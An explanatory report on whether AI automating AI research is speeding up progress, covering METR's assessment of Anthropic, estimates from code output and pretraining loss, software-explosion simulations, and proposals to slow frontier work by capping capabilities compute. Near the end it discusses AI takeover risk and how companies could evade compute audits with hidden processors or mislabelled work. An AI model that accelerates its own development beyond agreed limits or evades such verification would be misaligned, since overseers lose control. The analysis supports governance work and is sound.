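The automated company stands for AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Supporters of the argument expect the normal company to need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. Because the step from normal to automated is at least as large as the step from slow to normal, they conclude that full automation should make software progress at least ten times as fast. Their best guess is about 20 times.

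The argument works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, which they are only when ρ is close to zero. Ignoring differences in skill, the slow company has about 250 times less labour than the normal one. At ρ = 0 with equal weights, cutting labour 250-fold makes progress 16 times slower, and raising it 250-fold makes progress 16 times faster. At ρ = −0.4, the cut makes progress 57 times slower, while the increase makes it only 4.4 times faster. A sceptic can therefore agree that the slow company would make much slower progress and still expect only a small speed-up from automation.

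Defenders question why returns should start to run out exactly at the level of today's human researchers. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than humans could use the same formula to argue, wrongly, that human researchers would barely help them.

The sceptic's best answer is that the aliens could tell if labour were their bottleneck, because they would have idle processors and no wish to buy more. Human researchers constantly ask for more compute, and companies pay very high salaries, so neither input seems to be in surplus today. A rough balance is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it would still be something of a coincidence. The aliens might also find uses for spare processors, such as automatic searches that need little thought, in which case the formula exaggerates bottlenecks in both directions.

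The comparison with the slow company is also unfair in one respect. The company has 625,000 GPUs per researcher, but its methods were developed with far fewer. It has only a week, and most large training runs take longer than that. An industry that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its searches and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than today's industry, but nobody knows by how much. Automated companies would also start with methods developed under other conditions, so they may gain little at first and more once they have reorganised.

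### An experiment that varies both inputs

Data on past spending can't settle the argument, because compute, staff and model size all grew together. A randomised experiment could separate their effects, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run such trials to measure the elasticity.

Automated pipelines make such a trial easier because an operator can change agent labour as readily as the number of GPUs. The operator would run many copies of a pipeline on the same training problem, randomly giving some more agent time, some more experiment compute, and some more of both. Each copy would be scored by how much it reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

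The increases in labour would need to be large. With ten times the labour, the formulas predict 3.2 times the progress at ρ = 0 and 2.4 times at ρ = −0.4, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 1,000 times the labour, they predict 32 times and 4.9 times. The pipelines that receive more of both inputs are also essential, because extra agents often repeat each other's ideas, and this could be mistaken for a shortage of compute. If increasing both inputs tenfold produced much less than ten times the progress, duplication or a shortage of good ideas would be a more likely cause than a shortage of compute.

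The trial should also limit the size of the experiments. It could give pipelines equal total compute but cap their runs at a thousandth, a hundredth or a tenth of a target size. Researchers would then use each pipeline's best method to train a model at the target size. If the methods from the smallest runs worked as well as the others, that would support Davidson's view that more labour can get more research out of a fixed stock of compute. If they failed, the number of near-frontier experiments would be the better measure, and compute would become the bottleneck early.

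Academics could afford to run this test with a small target, but their result might not hold for models thousands of times larger. Only the leading companies can run it near the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues add that the elasticity may fall as one input becomes scarce, so a single measurement wouldn't settle its value permanently.

Companies could improve the existing estimates without experiments by publishing how they divide their research budgets. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report their spending on staff, experiments and AI agents. Even a few years of these figures from each company would replace the near-frontier estimate's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.

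## What the records of frontier AI companies show

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

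The 26% measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If it is a share of the time the research would otherwise have taken, and Claude's part now takes no time, the other 74% still takes as long as before. Research then goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's total spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI has also disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs. All these totals include compute used to serve customers, so they don't show how much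 either company spends on research.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Merging means accepting code into a shared codebase. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this would imply for research if a line of code were worth as much as before:

1. Researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, a figure that Kwa chose after asking people what seemed reasonable.
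2. Code output has risen by a factor of 8, and AI is assumed to give no help with anything else.
3. If coding and other work combine as labour and compute do in Greenblatt's function, total research output per person rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The result hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work, such as planning experiments. The elasticity in this table is between those two kinds of work, not between labour and compute.

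| Elasticity | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

With a low elasticity, researchers shift most of their time from coding to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. With a high elasticity, they spend nearly all day coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

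The eightfold rise in lines of code may overstate the rise in work done, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a comparable task. If the true factor is 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, and estimates a 1.84- to 2.08-fold gain in research output.

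People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such code may be useful, but saving an hour on it is worth less than saving an hour on an important experiment. People may write some of it because coding with AI is fun. The count also covers Anthropic's contributors in general, so it can rise because the company is building more products.

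Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, but some colleagues at METR disagree. Modest corrections can change the answer. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has almost no value, the eightfold rise in code shrinks to 2.7 times, and research output rises only 1.6 times. Redwood Research had made a similar point about the share of code that AI writes. Because AI produces low-value code so easily, engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code.

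Even Kwa's higher figure is compatible with a modest effect on the company as a whole. If researchers were 2.83 times as productive and experiment compute stayed the same, software progress would be 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic said that the acceleration from AI was well short of a doubling.

A fixed task avoids most of these problems. In METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, everyone had to speed up the same script, so no one got credit for writing extra code.

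### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether any of this makes models improve faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at the company from August 12 to October 29 and did as much work as two or three full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The company gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. The evaluators did not ask to try those models.

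The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
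| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is much wider because it also covers the choice of models and the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative choices and assumptions fit the data about equally well.

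METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an estimate published with an earlier Claude model was about 1.7, and that newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. These models also make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. A combination of the two also fits. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched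 the points quite well.

Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on a growing number of benchmarks, but benchmarks use tasks with clear answers. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. On the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, agents did the engineering well but the research badly, which is a reason not to assume that all research has sped up equally.

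### What METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors were probably important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. AI still mostly assisted human researchers.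 It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff saw early signs of this.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

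The public record can also omit details that appear in private documents. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

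METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Neither finding rules out a large contribution from the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

### Tadepalli's case for counting compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this contribution was probably large. If AI lets researchers write more experiments, processors to run them become more valuable, and a sensible company will use more of them. The calculation goes as follows:

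1. Greenblatt's function gives software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute here means R&D compute.
2. AI makes researchers K times as productive, so labour rises by a factor of K.
3. The value of one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. It rises when labour does, and returns to its old level only when compute has also risen by a factor of K. If each extra unit costs the same as the last, the company will buy that much.
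4. Progress therefore rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Measured by the exponents, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%.
5. METR's 80% then splits into 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute. The other 20% still belongs to other factors.

The shares in step 5 apply to factors that are multiplied together. If the whole 1.9-fold acceleration were counted as software progress, AI would contribute a factor of 1.33, R&D compute 1.26 and everything else 1.14, which multiply to about 1.9. K would then be about 1.67.

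One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Another said people could try ten ideas at once and see which worked.

### How far the result depends on the price of compute

Step 3 assumes that extra compute always costs the same. That is probably false, as Tadepalli accepts. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take processors away from training and customers, and each further transfer probably costs more than the last. Suppose the cost of an extra unit rises by a fixed factor every time R&D compute doubles. Solving step 3 again with this rising cost gives the following shares:

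| Cost of an extra unit after each doubling | AI's share | R&D compute's share | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 1.15 times | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 2 times | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| 2.5 times | 64% | 16% | 20% |

The claim that AI's share is below half is therefore fragile, since a cost increase of 15% per doubling would overturn it. The broader claim that R&D compute mattered is much more robust. According to Barlark, AI's share would reach 80% if the increase were 2.5 times per doubling, but that is 80% of the combined effect of AI and compute. Other factors account for a fifth of the total, so AI's share of the total would be 64%.

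Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust its R&D compute. If it had made less than about three-quarters of the ideal increase, AI's share of the combined effect would again be above half. For that share to reach 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the increase after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the main decisions a frontier company makes.

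AI's share of the total also depends on the exponents. At a constant cost, it is 80% of the labour exponent, so it falls below half only if that exponent is under 0.625. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put AI's share between 24% and 56%. Tadepalli expects the exponent to be below 0.55. His reasoning is that a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes, and Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share is lower still when compute gets more expensive. By Tadepalli's figures, it would stay under 75% of the combined effect even if the cost quadrupled with every doubling.

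Tadepalli infers the increase in R&D compute from the company's incentives, without a measurement of that compute over time. Only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration, and that trend was already steep. If R&D compute had been growing fourfold a year, like Anthropic's total spending, reaching 1.67 times the trend within a year would mean growth of almost sevenfold. The company could do that only by giving research a larger share of its processors or by buying processors much faster than before. Checking whether it did would require its internal accounts, because a single snapshot of how it divides its compute would not show the change over time.

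METR and Tadepalli may also be counting the same compute differently. If Anthropic bought extra processors because AI had made them more useful, it would not have had the extra compute without AI, so it is reasonable to credit AI with both its assistance and the compute. Barlark reports that Tadepalli offers this as a charitable reading of METR's 80%. But if Anthropic had kept its AI and held R&D compute to the old trend, the pace in the illustration would have been about 1.5 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. This second comparison is the relevant one for proposals to cap compute for capabilities research, such as Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

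*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must double, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Compute that a company buys because of AI doesn't fit clearly into either category. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

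### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra estimates how much researchers would have to speed up to account for the doubling in the pace of progress. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently its developers use that compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. It would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if it supplied half. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

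Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in efficiency, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the next ones take more work.

If experiment compute rises above its trend by the same factor as labour, as Tadepalli assumes, labour needs to rise only two- to threefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 falls within that range, while the Slack polls' 12 is closer to Cotra's ten. Neither figure is strong evidence. Kwa's is based on lines of code from the spring, and the polls' on employees' impressions in October, when they had better models. But if the gain in labour is nearer to 2.5 than to ten, a doubling is hard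 to explain without extra experiment compute.

### Training runs and experiments

Training compute is the compute used in the run that produces a finished model, and it does not include experiments. A company can double its experiments without training a larger model, so ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation.

Anthropic's largest training runs seem small compared with its total compute. Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. An H100 GPU running at about 40% of its peak speed does roughly 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours. At the price of nearly $7 an hour that Pakhomov and colleagues used, that would cost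 about $480 million, or 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The rest of that spending also covers serving customers and training other models, but it leaves plenty of room for experiments.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because better algorithms can be the main reason new models improve, while researchers need a great deal of compute to find those algorithms.

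Kaplan has seen internal data that outsiders have not. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, or from a few changes that save more compute as models grow.

### Seven times faster on one measure

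OpenAI's record uses a different measure of progress, *pretraining loss*, which is a model's prediction error on text it has not seen, measured before reinforcement learning turns the model into an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction. He published the company's results so that developers could compare their progress.

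*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.08 in the six months after February 2026, slightly more than in the previous three years. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

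The break doesn't show that research became seven times as fast, because OpenAI may have been catching up, as gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of compute kept growing. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied the accumulated improvements all at once, in a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. A few larger runs then used the spare compute. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to account for the break better. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas an acceleration driven by AI could continue.

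Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make fast progress that its loss record doesn't show.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss seems to have broken from its trend, while two broad indexes of capability stayed on theirs. METR researchers proposed a hypothesis on December 5 to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work on a problem, so a model that predicts text much better may not score correspondingly better when it can reason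 at length.

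## Forecasting the pace of research from compute

A feedback loop partly determines whether the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues. Better software lets the same processors run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. A production function describes research at a single moment, so a forecast has to add this loop to it.

### When progress speeds itself up

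Let A stand for the level of AI software, L for research labour and K for compute. Growth economists use a formula of this kind:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × F(L, K)^λ

F is the production function that combines labour and compute. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: if λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A. The condition for acceleration at fixed compute then follows in four steps:

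1. Greenblatt's production function is F = L^0.55 × K^0.45.
2. K is fixed and L is proportional to A, so F is proportional to A^0.55.
3. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(0.55λ − β).
4. It rises as software improves only if 0.55λ is greater than β.

When λ is 0.6, 0.55λ is 0.33. Each doubling of software then takes about 5% less time than the last if β is 0.25, and about 5% more if β is 0.4.

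If labour and compute are instead complements (ρ below zero), labour's exponent shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. If both inputs start with equal weight, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, acceleration requires a labour exponent above 0.25/0.6, or 0.42. The exponent starts at 0.5 and drops below 0.42 once labour has grown 2.3-fold at ρ = −0.4, 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2, or about 840-fold at ρ = −0.05. As F approaches its ceiling, more labour stops helping, and each doubling of software takes about 19% longer than the one before. A compute ceiling therefore eventually ends the acceleration, and the dispute is about how far software advances before that happens.

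### Forethought's estimate of the returns

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) write that progress accelerates if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They calculate r as λ times labour's exponent, divided by β. Their median values for these three parameters are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, which give an r of 1.2.

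They reached 1.2 by adjusting an estimate from computer vision:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after pretraining adds more | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer find easy ideas at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
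| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting estimate comes from data on both research effort and results. The adjustments to it are partly guesses, and leaving one out can reverse the conclusion. For example, without the adjustment for work after pretraining, the final estimate is about 0.8, which means progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance of at least some acceleration at about 60%.

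The speed of software progress is also uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how long efficiency takes to double. They include 16 months for training image-recognition systems, about eight months for training language models, and 3.6 months for the cost of running language models. The last figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The report's own estimate is about six months for both training and running a language model.

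### A simulated year

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI provides the 900-fold rise in research labour that Forethought's interviewees had imagined. Nobody knows when that will happen. A simple model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, listed in METR's index of research *Notes*, forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The model predates most of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI.

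The simulation holds compute constant and assumes that people never pause the work to check it. Software has recently doubled every three months, in a unit that counts any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice the number of AI researchers would. At the median, automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 11 days. Software can improve by another 11 years' worth of recent progress, or 44 doublings, before it reaches a physical limit, and r falls steadily to zero on the way. With every parameter at its median, the equations give this year:

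| Months since automation | Doublings so far | Pace relative to before automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 times |
| 2.7 | 8 | 9.3 times |
| 5.1 | 15 | 7.9 times |
| 7.3 | 20 | 5.4 times |
| 12.0 | 26 | 2.2 times |

Most of the speedup comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop raises the pace only slightly before the pace starts to fall. At the old rate, the year's 26 doublings would have taken six and a half years. Software supplied about half of recent AI progress, so the year's software gains equal a little over three years of overall progress. They would also let the same processors run 67 million times as many AI researchers, which a sceptic could reasonably doubt.

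Davidson and Houlden then drew the parameters at random many times. In about 60% of the simulations, software alone produced at least three years of overall progress in one year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten. The shares fell to about 40% and 10% for the same amounts of progress in four months. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model changed the one-year results by only one or two percentage points. The physical limit is one of the weakest inputs, because it rests on a comparison with how efficiently people learn and on guesses about how far AI could improve on the human brain.

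### Sceptics' assumptions and slower compute growth

The simulation uses ρ = 0. The next table adds −0.2, the low end of Davidson's likely range, and −0.4, Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing. It keeps equal weights, λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25. The pace starts at eight times the old one, except at ρ = −0.4, where 900 times the labour raises it only 4.8-fold. The table counts both the faster research and the larger training runs that compute growth allows.

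| Growth in compute during the year | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 3.3 times | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

Each entry is the overall AI progress in the first year after full automation, measured against the recent rate. With constant compute and ρ = −0.4, 900 times the research labour produces barely more progress than an ordinary year does now. Compute growth matters most at ρ = −0.4, where it adds about 70% to the year's progress, compared with less than 30% at ρ = 0. The columns for −0.2 and −0.4 leave out the physical limit on software, which would lower their values further.

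The 3.3 in the bottom row is the annual growth in the total computing power of AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculation. No company publishes its R&D compute over time, so forecasts must assume that research keeps a steady share of this total. Epoch AI expects growth in AI compute to slow. Investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars are likely to expand in steps, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale also lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing a product.

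A slowdown would have a larger effect if it came before AI could replace researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's units, software improves 16-fold a year. This makes new ideas harder to find, which would by itself halve the growth rate each year (16^−0.25 = 0.5). Research inputs also triple each year, which nearly doubles the growth rate (3^0.6 = 1.9). The two effects almost cancel, which fits the steady progress of recent years. If both staff and compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and AI gave no extra help, software progress would eventually slow to a little over a third of its old pace.

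### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The feedback loop already operates in a weaker form, because AI helps human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by multiplying three quantities:

1. **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.
2. **Effect of efficiency on capability.** The relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a value of about 6.5.
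3. **Effect of capability on research.** Reported gains in engineers' productivity suggest that each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

The product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if the product were above 1, which would require a gain of about 15% per point instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and note that the gain per point has been rising. The assumption that inputs grow threefold a year may also be out of date already, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

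A product above 1 could also be temporary, because agents may improve only the parts of AI development that they can test quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that agents will do well at improving prompts and the tools around a model, because each test uses few resources, and less well at pretraining, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at scale. Code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. After that, progress would depend on the parts that agents could not improve.

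In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that none of the evidence for such bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper adds a slower loop through the economy, in which more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more processors. Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves this loop out, which makes it conservative in that respect.

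### Why ten times the trials is not ten times the discoveries

In most of science, a discovery such as a better battery or vaccine doesn't produce more scientists, so L stays the same. β still applies, but without the feedback loop that could offset it. If λ is 0.6, a one-off tenfold rise in trials would make progress about four times as fast at first, but the gain would fade as researchers used up the easier ideas.

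Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the fall in research productivity in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. At that rate, the industry needed ten times the research effort about every 35 years to keep the same pace. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine.

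Trials are also only part of the work, so Amdahl's law limits the gain. The shares below are illustrative, but the fields differ in roughly this order:

| Field | What tests an idea | Share of time that compute can shorten | Speed-up from ten times faster computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | A proof checker | 95% | 6.9 times |
| AI software | Training runs, some of them very large | 80% | 3.6 times |
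| Materials | Simulation, then making and measuring samples | 50% | 1.8 times |
| Medicines | Laboratory work, then years of clinical trials | 10% | 1.1 times |

Choosing candidates more effectively could raise the lower figures, but fast progress in AI research may not carry over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising algorithms and solving some kinds of mathematical problems, while the abilities that matter for the wider economy improve more slowly.

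### Slowing progress by moving compute

If R&D compute helps set the pace, limiting it should slow AI down. In November 2026 Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that AI companies move compute out of capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. They illustrate the shift with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
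| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that capping capabilities compute at 15% of the total from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by about a year. They expect this to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Under the feedback formula, if agents did all the research and λ were 0.6, cutting capabilities compute from 64% to 15% of the total would immediately slow software progress to roughly 42% of its previous pace.

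The proposal depends on outsiders being able to check the figures:

1. The company logs every job on its processors, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, and the model or code involved.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
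4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Larsen and Dean concede that this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, which could rent processors that the auditor doesn't know about or label capabilities work as something else. Even an honest company would find it hard to define what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean believe extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. Hidden processors would undermine other rules too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research, including a delay before a company uses a new model, requires knowing what the company's processors are doing.

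Another problem is that rivals may ignore the cap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries use 64% of their compute for capabilities research and only American companies cut their share to 15%, those companies would still have about twice as much compute for that research as China. The margin would shrink or disappear if China pooled its processors in one project while American companies stayed separate.

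It also matters whether the compute for extra safety research comes from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from either. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, doing so early lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one percentage point more. Larsen and Dean's plan instead gives customers more compute. The two analyses have different aims, and Gan's result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces benefits.

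### Six weeks that may delay AI by three days

According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

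The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the project's model slightly understates this postponement. Six weeks can matter a lot in a race between companies even if it hardly changes when a capability arrives. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods. The estimate would be too low if researchers needed the new AI model to make their next advances.

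Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how much waiting would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
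|---|---|---|---|
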